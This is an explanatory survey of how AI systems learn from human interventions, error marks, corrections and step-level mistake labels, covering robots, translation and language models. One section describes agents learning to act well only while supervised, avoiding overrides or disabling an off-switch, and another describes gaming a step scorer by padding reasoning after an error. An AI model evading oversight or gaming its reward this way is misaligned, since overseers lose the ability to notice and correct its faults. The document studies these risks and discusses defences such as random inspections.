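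Four people then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger learned something useful but relied too much on poor corrections, and RLIF failed to learn within the allotted 8,000 or 12,000 steps. On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort.

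The differences were largest for two-armed robots that started with a large pretrained policy. With Q-OIL, the robots put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 per cent of attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 per cent. With the best competing method, which combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections, they never succeeded with the bottle and poured the beans in 30 per cent of attempts. The coffee figures come from only ten attempts per method.

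RLIF failed here, but it learned to insert a peg in 20 minutes. The difference could come from the operators, the tasks or the training budgets, and neither study separates their effects. Q-OIL also needs a signal for task success, which RLIF was designed to work without. The choice between copying and exploring matters less when the corrections are good. With simulated experts that always succeeded, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL.

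The evidence so far suggests that the timing of an intervention teaches more than the action when people judge better than they act and step in soon after things go wrong. If they wait until the agent stalls, their actions can be more useful than their timing, provided the agent can learn in some other way which actions work.

### What silence means

Someone who watches a robot and does nothing is also giving it feedback. Spencer and colleagues assume that the person has a standard of "good enough" and steps in as soon as the robot falls below it. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, sorts each run into three parts and trains a cost estimate to fit them:

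- Actions well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost should be below a threshold.
- Actions just before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above it.
- The person's own actions should cost less than the alternatives in the same situation.

The designer has to decide how many steps count as "just before" an intervention. Spencer and colleagues, in tests with a small model car, used the last 15 steps because the car planned 15 steps ahead and often committed to a bad move well before it got into trouble.

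An agent can learn from when a person takes over and when they stay silent, even without using the person's actions. If it learns only whether each step was good enough, for instance from an emergency stop, it can provably become nearly as good at staying within the person's standard as any policy it could have learned. It won't learn which of two acceptable routes the person prefers, because the person stays silent on both.

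With a human supervisor, Expert Intervention Learning trained the model car to take a sharp corner without colliding. HG-DAgger did the same with less feedback, 223 human actions against 311, but its car weaved. Its final policy scored 0.0217 on a measure of jerky steering, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. HG-DAgger had little to copy except the driver's recoveries, which are jerky, while Expert Intervention Learning also used the long, smooth stretches when the driver did not intervene.

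Silence is informative only if the person would have spoken up. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model this decision directly. In their model, a person compares the value of their own preferred action with the value of what they expect the robot to do, and subtracts the effort of stepping in. The probability of a takeover is

P(takeover) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c),

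where c is the effort and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The person has to rely on an expectation because they usually can't see the robot's action before it happens. Their decision also depends on the stakes. A person who sees a robot arm swinging towards a glass jar will probably grab it, but may let the same movement go if the jar is plastic, so silence about the plastic jar doesn't mean that the movement was good.

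Suppose the owner's action would be better than the coffee robot's by 2 if the robot is about to make a mistake, and no better if the robot is doing fine. The table shows what the robot can infer when the owner is sitting next to it (c = 1) and when the owner has to get up from the sofa (c = 3).

| Effort of stepping in | Chance of takeover if a mistake is coming | Chance if all is well | Silence favours "all is well" by | Takeover favours "mistake" by |
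|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 5.3 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |
| c = 3 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 1.2 to 1 | 118 to 1 |

When stepping in takes little effort, silence and takeovers are equally strong evidence. When it takes a lot of effort, silence is almost no evidence, but a takeover is close to proof that something was wrong. An owner distracted by a phone call is an extreme example of the high-effort case. A robot that assumes stepping in takes little effort (c = 1) will mistake that owner's silence for approval.

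MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do, to predict when people step in and what they do. In simulation, it matched or beat every other method on four tasks after a single round of 15 episodes, but it had an advantage because the simulated people stepped in according to its own model. In a test with a real person and robot arm, the robot had to put an octagonal block through the right hole. Its starting policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, could not complete the task. After four rounds of three runs each, MILE succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

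Korkmaz and Bıyık then tested the model with ten participants, who intervened in about 30 to 40 per cent of steps. It predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. Like RLIF's model, it uses only the current situation, though they acknowledge that people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. If *Q-OIL* is right that people respond to stalls, silence early in a stall shows patience more than approval.

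People also have different standards for when to intervene. Spencer and colleagues simulated experts with different thresholds. An expert who intervened constantly wasted effort and kept the agent from seeing its own mistakes, while one who almost never intervened taught it very little. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) uses their division into good and bad stretches but not their learning method, because such methods work well only if the person intervenes consistently.

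Watching a robot all the time is also tiring. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train an agent to predict when a person would step in and to ask for help then. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) also has the robot request takeovers, and uses each one to adjust when the robot asks next. These methods require less attention from the person, but silence no longer signals approval, since someone waiting for a request hasn't approved what the robot does in between.

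### Could an agent learn to avoid alarming its supervisor?

RLIF gives an agent the highest possible reward if nobody ever takes over. The agent can achieve this by doing the task well, but also by behaving in ways that don't worry the person watching. A supervisor can react only to what they notice, so a fault they never see doesn't lower its reward. The coffee robot might keep away from the child when its owner is in the room and brush past the child when the owner is in the kitchen. It could learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to fewer takeovers.

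Theoretical work supports part of this worry. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse agents whose supervisor can replace their chosen action with another. Some common learning algorithms ignore these overrides, while others learn to avoid any that lower their reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarizes these results and describes a version of the SARSA algorithm that learns from the action carried out rather than the one it chose, and tries to disable the off-switch. Langlois and Everitt conclude that developers can prevent this by choosing the right algorithm. That may not be enough for RLIF, which penalizes the agent for the takeover itself, so an algorithm that ignored overrides would still learn to avoid whatever triggers them.

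The experiments with RLIF show no sign of concealment, but they gave the agents little opportunity for it. On the pen task, takeovers became rarer as the success rate rose, as one would hope. But the simulated supervisor checked every action with a value function, and the real operator was watching a peg go into a hole, which is hard to fake. Luo and colleagues did not run a more demanding test like the one in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which an agent can see whether its supervisor is present and should behave the same either way.

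In a milder version of the problem, Spencer and colleagues' overly tolerant expert hardly ever stepped in, so the number of takeovers would have looked excellent even though the agent had failed to learn the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that fewer interventions don't necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase. It recommends recording the takeovers and outcome of each run, along with the action the robot proposed and the one it carried out.

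*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspections, which give an agent a constant reason to behave as if someone were watching. The coffee robot's owner could occasionally review the recording of a run that seemed to go well and mark anything they would have stopped if they had been watching.

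## Do people teach a language system better by marking errors or by fixing them?

On the five-dial lock, marking saves a person work only if a correction takes more than five times as long as a mark. Researchers have measured that ratio with real people in machine translation, where translators already correct machine output for a living, which is called post-editing. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) reports the first user study to compare post-editing with marking the wrong words.

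### Ten annotators and two ways to train

The annotators were ten native German speakers with advanced English, most of them students of translation or interpreting. They worked on English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Each person marked the wrong words in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more. This produced 1,042 marked and 1,035 corrected translations for training. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one.

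A translation system writes one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability p that depends on the source sentence and the words written so far. With corrections, training imitates the person's text by maximising

Σ log p(corrected word | source, earlier corrected words).

With marks, training uses the system's own text and maximises

Σ δ · log p(system's word | source, system's earlier words),

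where δ is 0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. This makes unmarked words more likely and marked words less likely. Nobody supplies a replacement, so what the system already knows determines which words take the place of a marked one.

The researchers scored the output against independent human translations. TER measures how much editing the output needs to match the human translation, so lower is better. BLEU and METEOR measure overlap with the human translation, so higher is better.

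| Training signal | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| All corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Corrections on a fifth of the data | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All marks | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One score per sentence, from corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| One score per sentence, from marks | 57.6 | 24.5 | 43.8 |

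For the same number of sentences, marks and corrections did equally well on TER and BLEU, and corrections did slightly better on METEOR. For a teacher with limited time, it is fairer to compare them at equal effort. All the marks took roughly as much effort as a fifth of the corrections, and in that comparison marks did better on TER and BLEU and tied on METEOR. Marks were more efficient once total annotation time reached about 5.5 hours.

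Three bilingual raters also compared about 120 translations from each trained system with the original system's. Excluding identical translations, they preferred the new version in 43 per cent of cases after training on marks and judged it worse in 36 per cent. After training on corrections, the figures were 49 and 35 per cent. Neither kind of feedback reliably improved individual translations.

### What goes wrong with each

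An annotator can't mark a word that isn't there, or show that two words should change places. If a sentence's only fault is a missing word, it gets no marks, and training then makes every word in it more likely.

Correctors, by contrast, changed too much. They left only 3 sentences (0.3 per cent) untouched, while markers left 26 per cent untouched. In translating "It was a thick forest", the system chose a German word for "thick" that doesn't suit forests. The corrector replaced that word but also replaced a good translation of "it was" with a longer phrase, so a system that imitates this correction learns the unnecessary change too.

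Correctors also let some of the system's mistakes through, especially when something else in the sentence more obviously needed fixing. Kreutzer and colleagues describe a case where the system changed the name of the software cadnano to "Caboano", and the misspelling stayed in the corrected text.

Annotators agreed with each other less when marking errors than when correcting them. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. They were also less consistent with themselves when sentences were repeated, scoring 0.52 for marks and 0.82 for corrections. These figures are based on the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, so they measure agreement on how bad a translation was, not on which words were wrong.

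### Did it matter where the marks were?

The last two rows of the table make it unclear how much the location of the marks matters. For these rows, the researchers gave every word in an annotated sentence the same weight, based on the share of the sentence's words that the person had marked or corrected. This discards the location of the errors, yet the scores from marks kept 1.0 of the 1.2 points of improvement in TER, and the scores from corrections kept all of it.

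Random marks achieved only 0.5 of the 1.2 points, but this can be reconciled with the result for sentence scores. The program that placed the random marks marked each word with probability one half, whatever the quality of the sentence, so the marks gave no information about where the errors were or how many there were. The sentence scores left out only where the errors were. Taken at face value, the results imply that of the 0.7 points between real and random marks, about 0.5 came from knowing how bad each sentence was and about 0.2 from knowing where it was bad. A cleaner test would have kept the number of marks in each sentence and shuffled their positions.

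This split is rough because the paper's formula for the sentence score doesn't make clear whether a "marked" word is a right one or a wrong one, and the differences are small. Random marks also produced a significant improvement over the original system, so part of the gain may have come simply from training on TED talks.

Evidence from a larger experiment is more favourable to marking where errors occur. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used about 59,000 competition translations in which professionals had marked each error and its severity. Their method imitates the text before the first error, lowers the probability of each marked passage as a whole, and ignores any unmarked text after the first error. Penalising the whole passage lets the system learn which part to avoid. If "disguise" is wrong and the system writes it in two pieces, "dis" and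 "guise", only the first piece needs to become less likely.

They compared this with a version that used one label per translation, imitating translations without errors and penalising the rest. On MetricX, an automatic error score where lower is better, the English-to-German system improved from 4.20 to 3.16 with whole-translation labels and to 2.88 with marked passages. From Chinese to English, the two versions were nearly tied, at 3.99 and 3.97. The whole-translation label was cruder than the sentence score in the 2020 study, because a translation with one wrong comma got the same label as a nonsensical one. So the German result shows that marks work better than a yes-or-no label, but their advantage over a good rating might be smaller.

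The German experiments also indicate that error marks helped most by showing the system where to stop imitating. In a version trained only on the competition entries, imitating everything gave a MetricX score of 3.57, where lower is better. Leaving out the marked words improved the score to 3.49, and penalising them improved it to 3.33. Ignoring everything after the first error brought it down to 2.94, the largest improvement of the three, though the same step made no difference in translation from Chinese to English.

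### Marks in a prompt

A large language model can use error marks without further training, because a person can put them in its prompt. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, hired three professional translators to mark wrong words in German translations of software documentation. The researchers then asked a model to correct each translation, with or without the marks. Both prompts included five similar sentences, each with its machine translation and a good human one.

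Without the marks, Llama 13B, which had written the translations, mostly left them unchanged. It changed 7 per cent of the words that the translators considered wrong, and 15 per cent when it was given the marks. In the 100 sentences where it had changed the most marked words, human judges found 32 per cent of its corrections right when it had no marks and 67 per cent when it had them.

The overall scores hardly changed when the researchers added marks. BLEU rose from 29.8 to 30.1, and TER got slightly worse, from 54.6 to 54.7. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, changed 77 per cent of the wrong words without marks and 78 per cent with them. The marks helped this model more by reducing the share of correct words it changed, from 16 per cent to 14.

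The annotators agreed better on which words were wrong (an alpha of 0.47) than on the share of wrong words in a sentence (0.31). The 2020 study measured only the share, so its low agreement on marks may understate how well people agreed on which words were wrong.

The prompts also show how marks and corrections can work together. In one example, the system had translated "environment variable" with the German word for the natural environment. The mark showed that the term was wrong, and a stored human translation of a similar sentence supplied the right one. Someone has to write that translation once, but a mark may be enough whenever the system mistranslates the term again.

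### Highlights and edits for chatbots

Chatbot answers are longer than single sentences, and people often disagree about what makes them good. Developers usually ask people to choose the better of two answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to choose the better answer, highlight passages they liked or disliked, and tick reasons. On average, the annotators highlighted 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

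The model being trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, did the fixing. It rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and each new version was treated as preferred to the one before it. This turned 277 annotated answers into 1,303 comparisons, each between two versions that differed by a single change.

Human judges then ranked the models on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The original model scored 1383, the one trained on ordinary comparisons 1465, and the one trained on step-by-step rewrites 1634. By the standard Elo formula, the model trained on rewrites would beat the one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73 per cent of the time. It still scored 1620 when the number of comparisons was cut to 277, so its advantage did not depend on having more comparisons. But there were only 263 human judgements in total, and the confidence interval for the gap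 between rewrites and ordinary comparisons ran from 4 points to 247.

All this took people only 9 per cent longer than choosing between the answers, 455 seconds per pair instead of 419. The extra 36 seconds covered about ten highlighted passages with almost four reasons each, which is too short to be all the time that highlighting took. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that people already have to think through their reasons to choose, so writing them down adds little time. Annotators showed negligible agreement on the exact passages, which the researchers treat as a sign of varied tastes, since nobody had to highlight every fault.

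The study doesn't show how much the location alone helped, because the rewriting model was also given the reasons. The study also had no group of people who fixed the answers themselves.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did collect human edits, on a much larger scale, with more than 7,000 people taking part. Some wrote critiques of chatbot answers, and others edited the answers to address the critiques. In the early stages, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers' explanation is that deleting text is easier than writing it.

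Training a model to imitate human edits directly also worked poorly. People keep most of the original words when they edit, so the model can get most words right by copying. It returned about 30 per cent of answers unchanged, even when the critique named clear problems. The copying stopped after the researchers trained the model further to prefer good edits over both bad edits and unchanged answers.

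One test used an editing model trained without the critiques. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, its edits lowered the score from 85.0 to 84.5, while a comparable model with critiques reached 86.4. On the easier requests in AlpacaEval, the model without critiques scored higher, at 67.4 against 64.4. The Arena Hard differences are about as large as the margin of error, so they are only weak evidence that written critiques help most with hard requests.

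### Copying a correction, or learning from the change

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that someone who edits a translation shows that they prefer the new version to the old one. A program can therefore learn from the comparison as well as imitate the edited text, without any extra work from the editor. In the paper's experiments, the best results came from imitating the edits first and then training on the comparisons.

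*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is better to imitate edited answers and when it is better to compare them with the originals. If people only partly fix what is wrong, imitation has a limit that more data can't remove. Its guarantee allows a remaining error of the order of (1 − γ) · D, where γ is the lowest probability that an edit produces the ideal answer and D is the distance between the original model's answers and ideal ones. The guarantee for comparisons has no such term, because an edit only has to improve the answer, but it requires the edits to cover enough of the possible answers.

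Language models played the users in this test. A thorough editor fixed everything it disliked, and a partial editor fixed only some of it each time. The table shows how much a thorough editor still had to change after training, relative to the answer's length, so lower is better.

| Use of the edits | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
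|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Text to imitate | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation helped a lot with a thorough editor and hardly at all with a partial one, as expected from the theory. Training on the edits through both imitation and comparisons worked far better than either alone. For emails, comparisons alone did as well as the combination or better. Models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, which may explain why one of them did worse than no training. Every row uses the same edits, so the differences come entirely from how the program uses them.

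A correction also keeps traces of the draft it started from. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), a simulated user edits a summary about hot dogs to suit young children. The edited text keeps the draft's question-and-answer format, which the user had never wanted.

A correction that stays close to the draft can help if the system that wrote the draft is also the one learning, because the correction is then close to what it can already produce. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (Ling and Fidler, 2017), people corrected a system's image captions and explained the mistakes. A system trained on one caption per image scored 104.9 with freshly written human captions, 105.5 when corrected captions replaced some of them, and 106.0 when it also had the explanations. The differences are small, but only about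 a third of the images had a corrected caption.

Corrections tend to stay close to the text they fix, which becomes a disadvantage when a company replaces its system and keeps the old corrections. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Amazon, using about 24,000 human corrections of an older English-to-Hindi system. The corrected text was closer to the old system's output than to the new model's in 55 per cent of cases, and closer to the new model's in 24 per cent. It was also usually worse than what the new model could write, except in a few respects such as conversational style.

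Training the new model to imitate these corrections increased the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points. Standard training on comparisons between the drafts and the corrections lowered it by 0.4 points. The researchers' method makes both texts less probable, the old draft more so than the correction, while a penalty keeps the new model close to its own translations. Another term limits how much the model can change at each word. The model can then learn the direction of the editors' changes without copying the corrected text. The method increased the pass rate by 14.9 points according to an AI judge, and by 13.8 points according to professional translators on a smaller sample.

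The method made some translations less accurate, and it suits only corrections that are worse than the new model's own translations. The researchers had also selected corrections that improved style and punctuation. With unselected corrections of translations into Turkish, the gain was 4.6 points.

The results from Dhaipule and colleagues also cast some doubt on the scores in the 2020 comparison. When they measured overlap with the human corrections, imitation raised BLEU by 8.4 points and their own method lowered it by 1.0, even though their method ranked higher on quality. The 2020 study scored against independent translations, which avoids favouring imitation in this way, but a good translation can still lose points for using different words.

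### When marks are worth more than fixes

None of these studies compares human marks, human fixes and whole-answer comparisons for the same amount of human time. The 2020 translation study comes closest to doing this for marks and fixes, and the highlighting study comes closest for marks and comparisons. In both, marks improved the system more relative to the human effort they took.

The likely reason is that a person has to read the text whatever feedback they give. With a long chatbot answer, reading takes most of the time, so highlighting takes only a little longer than choosing between answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of long answers to questions in which marking the errors took about as long as labelling the whole answer. Fixing also requires the person to find and write something better, which takes more work the more faults there are.

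Marking errors is therefore a better use of a teacher's time than fixing them when the system can already produce the right words and only needs a signal showing which of its words are wrong. The advantage is greater when there is plenty of output to mark, since a teacher can mark about five sentences in the time it takes to fix one. Marking could take even less of a teacher's time if a model did it, as in *Text2Grad* (2025), where GPT-4o picks out the good and poor phrases.

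Fixing an answer is worth the extra effort when something is missing or the system doesn't know the right answer. In *HelpSteer3*, edits to programming answers added 782 characters on average, over a third of the original length. *HelpSteer3* attributes this to added comments, explanations and handling of cases that the original code didn't cover, none of which a mark could have supplied. The researchers didn't send editors the answers that most annotators had judged perfect, or those so unhelpful that someone would have had to rewrite them from scratch.

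Some of the student translators divided the work in a similar way when they could choose. The policy they described most often was to correct a sentence if it needed extra words or a new order, and to mark it if a word was wrong and finding the right one would take effort. Others decided by sentence length or generally kept to one method. The ten annotators chose marking for 62 per cent of sentences, but six of them said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting, even though marking was faster and, at a fixed fee, paid more per hour.

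## What can a language model do with the location of its mistake alone?

If a mistaken step in a language model's written reasoning is marked, the model can go back to that step and try again, just as it can revise a translation using marked words.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested how well this works. They had PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google model, write 2,186 step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order. People labelled the first wrong step in solutions to the first four kinds, and a program did most of the labelling for the brackets.

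Language models in 2023 were bad at finding the step that contained the mistake. GPT-4 did best, with 53 per cent right, and PaLM 2 Unicorn got at most 25 per cent. People with no special expertise rarely disagreed about which step it was.

The researchers then used the labels to help PaLM 2 Unicorn repair its own solutions:

1. A program kept every step before the first error and deleted the rest.
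2. The model wrote the wrong step again, with some randomness, until it produced something different. It had up to eight tries.
3. The model finished the solution from there, choosing the likeliest word each time, as it had originally.

The location determined only which steps to keep and which one to redo, and nobody told the model what the mistake was. For comparison, the researchers also sent the model back to a random step.

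| Task | Average steps | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 24% | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 44% | 20% | 7% | 7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 37% | 22% | 11% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18% | 11% | 0% | 9% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 18% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

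The model fixed far more answers when given the true location of its mistake than when given a random one, especially in the long bracket puzzles, where a random guess rarely hits the right step.

The model lost some right answers because a solution can contain a mistake that doesn't affect the final answer. In one word-sorting solution, the model left "hypochlorite" out of the list at step 4 but put it back in the final answer. Redoing a step like that can only make the answer worse. These losses matter more when a model is usually right. If the rates in the table held, a model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy on the shuffled-objects task would rise to 69 per cent, while one that starts at 99 per cent would fall to 93. The break-even point would be about 87 per cent. The loss figures are rough because, for most tasks, they are based on only 45 right answers.

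### Why a location can be enough

Suppose a model gives the wrong next step a probability of 60 per cent, the right one 30 per cent, and everything else 10 per cent. If it always takes the most likely step, it will make the same mistake every time. Once a mark rules that step out, the right step has a probability of 30/40, or 75 per cent, and the model can choose it without learning a new skill.

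If the right step had started with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the same mark would raise it to only 0.25 per cent, and the model would need about 400 tries on average. It would be in nearly the same position as the learner with the five-dial lock, who has to work through the wrong digits one at a time.

A model that needs several tries to produce the right step also has to detect when it has produced it. Tyen and colleagues' procedure accepted the first step that differed from the mistaken one, without checking whether it was right.

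Such a check can help agents a great deal when they work with software. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The software agents failed to notice their first mistake by reasoning alone in 76 per cent of cases, but they still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because a failing test exposed the error and a passing test confirmed the repair. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks, since they had less feedback on whether a repair had worked. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers treat this contrast as provisional.

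### Can newer models find the mistake themselves?

If a model could find its own first error, nobody would need to mark it, and the model wouldn't have to be right every time. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying accuracy. On most tasks, the gains from going back to the step the error-finder flagged exceeded the losses once it was right 60 to 70 per cent of the time.

Language models often fail to find the mistake in a wrong solution even when they are given a correct one. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested how well models find the first error in wrong solutions to maths problems, with and without a reference solution. The reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 54 to 64 per cent on school problems and from 39 to 44 per cent on competition problems. A reference solution may use a different method from the student's, so the steps of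 the two may not line up. The researchers therefore had each model rewrite the reference to follow the student's method, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on competition problems to 49 per cent.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in mathematics, got worse with this help, falling from 45 to 19 per cent on school problems. In its corrected versions, it often left the first error in place and invented later steps that led to the reference answer. Across all the models, being able to solve a problem had little to do with being able to find the student's mistake.

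Stronger reasoning models did better on harder material. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent over 500 hours checking 200 solutions by leading models, mostly to open-ended olympiad problems. GPT-5 scored 71 at finding the first error, on a scale that averages accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. GPT-4.1 scored 52, barely above the 50 a model would get by never reporting an error.

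Mistakes are even harder to find in long agent runs. Rahman and colleagues had people label the first mistake in each failed run and asked six models to find it. No model found it in more than a third of the software or terminal runs, and in software the models found it in 7 to 27 per cent of runs. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in only 22 per cent of software runs but came within three steps in 49 per cent.

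| Material | Best model tested | Score for finding the first error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | GPT-4 | 53% | Tyen and colleagues |
| School maths, with a reference solution | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 64% | Srivatsa and colleagues |
| Competition maths, with a rewritten reference | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 51% | Srivatsa and colleagues |
| Olympiad-level maths | GPT-5 | 71 (never reporting an error scores 50) | Pandit and colleagues |
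| Biological data analysis, about 10 steps | GPT-5.5 | 63% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Terminal tasks, about 33 steps | GPT-5.5 | 32% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Software repair, about 28 steps | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | Rahman and colleagues |

The scores come from different tests, so they don't trace progress on any one task. Some failures also have no single location. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43 per cent of failed runs, because the failure built up gradually.

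Models seem better at naming the kind of mistake than at locating it. In *VERSE* (2026), a supervising model examined 1,354 runs, each with one fault the researchers had inserted. The model included the right kind of fault among its candidates 98.7 per cent of the time and ranked it first 62 per cent of the time. It identified the exact step in only 36.9 per cent of runs.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested 13 models newer than those in the table, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office. Each model had to name a step and one replacement action. A program then restored the shop to the moment before that step, carried out the replacement, and let the original agent continue from there five times. The score was the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeated its original action.

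Grok 4.7 scored highest, with 51 points, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 43. The differences between models were too small to support a ranking, and the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning effort. There were five failures that no model could repair. So current models can often diagnose a failed run well enough to repair it, but a person who points to the right step would still help in many cases.

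### Training on step labels

Developers can also train a model to find mistakes. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, an influential early collection of labels for such training. It contains step-by-step solutions to competition maths problems, with the first wrong step marked. Tyen and colleagues borrowed the labelling method, in which annotators judge each step as right or wrong and stop at the first wrong one, since later steps may depend on it.

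A program can produce labels too. *ReCast* describes the benchmark Who&When Pro, whose creators inserted an error into successful agent runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This gave them 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the error is known.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on 1,904 labelled runs. Another model first wrote an explanation for every label, and Scout learned to produce both. They then had Scout label runs itself and rewarded it for matching the human labels. Scout found the first mistake in a run more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. When it chose among several attempts at the same task, success rose from 82 to 90 per cent on terminal tasks, though only from 76 to 78 per cent on software repair.

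To reward the model for this practice, Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of right steps that it labeled correctly by the share of wrong steps that it caught. Suppose a run has 27 right steps and 3 wrong ones. A model that calls every step right scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a model that catches one wrong step but also flags nine right ones scores 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22. If the two shares were averaged instead, both models would score 0.5, and the second would gain nothing by looking for mistakes. Rahman and colleagues also gave a smaller reward for judging correctly whether the run contained a mistake at all.

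A step scorer can also learn to predict which step is labelled as the mistake without learning to recognise mistakes. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent played a text game. Because of how the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the step containing the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on the benchmark's labels found that step almost every time, while GPT-4.1, without this training, found it in 59 per cent of runs. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. The models they tested without this training lost at most 9 points.

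If a scorer like this supplied the reward in training, an agent could escape the penalty for a mistake just by writing more reasoning after it. Xu and Gao tested only the scorers, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

Step scorers have also been less useful as a source of reward than their detailed feedback suggests. Pandit and colleagues cite work in which rewarding individual steps improved reasoning only a little more than rewarding final answers. They attribute the small difference to scorers that measure only whether a step could still lead to the right answer. Their own tests also showed that the poorer scorers marked nearly every step correct.

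### How a critique enters training

Going back to a marked step repairs one answer, but the model may make the same mistake next time. To change its first attempt, developers have to use the feedback in training.

A common way to train reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model answers a question several times, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the answers are wrong, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

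Critique-GRPO adds answers that the model could reach only with help. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a critic comment on the answers when all of them are wrong. The model then rewrites them, and some of the rewrites join the group. If one right rewrite joins seven wrong answers, the average score becomes 1/8, which puts the rewrite 7/8 above average and each wrong answer 1/8 below. Training makes the rewrite more likely as a response to the original question without the critique, so that the model can later answer such questions unaided.

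The researchers compared three kinds of critique. They first tried them on the 29 per cent of training questions that the model Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong on all four tries after ordinary GRPO training. They then trained two models with each kind and averaged their scores on eight sets of reasoning problems.

| Critique | Persistent failures repaired | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Qwen3-8B after training |
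|---|---|---|---|
| None (best GRPO variant) | – | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 7% | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| "Incorrect", with the right final answer | 7% | 45.3 | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step evaluation | 55% | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Giving the model the right final answer fixed no more of the persistent failures than telling it "incorrect", while the step-by-step evaluation fixed about eight times as many. A final answer of 7/25 shows what the result should have been, but not which step to change. Other corrections may be limited in the same way.

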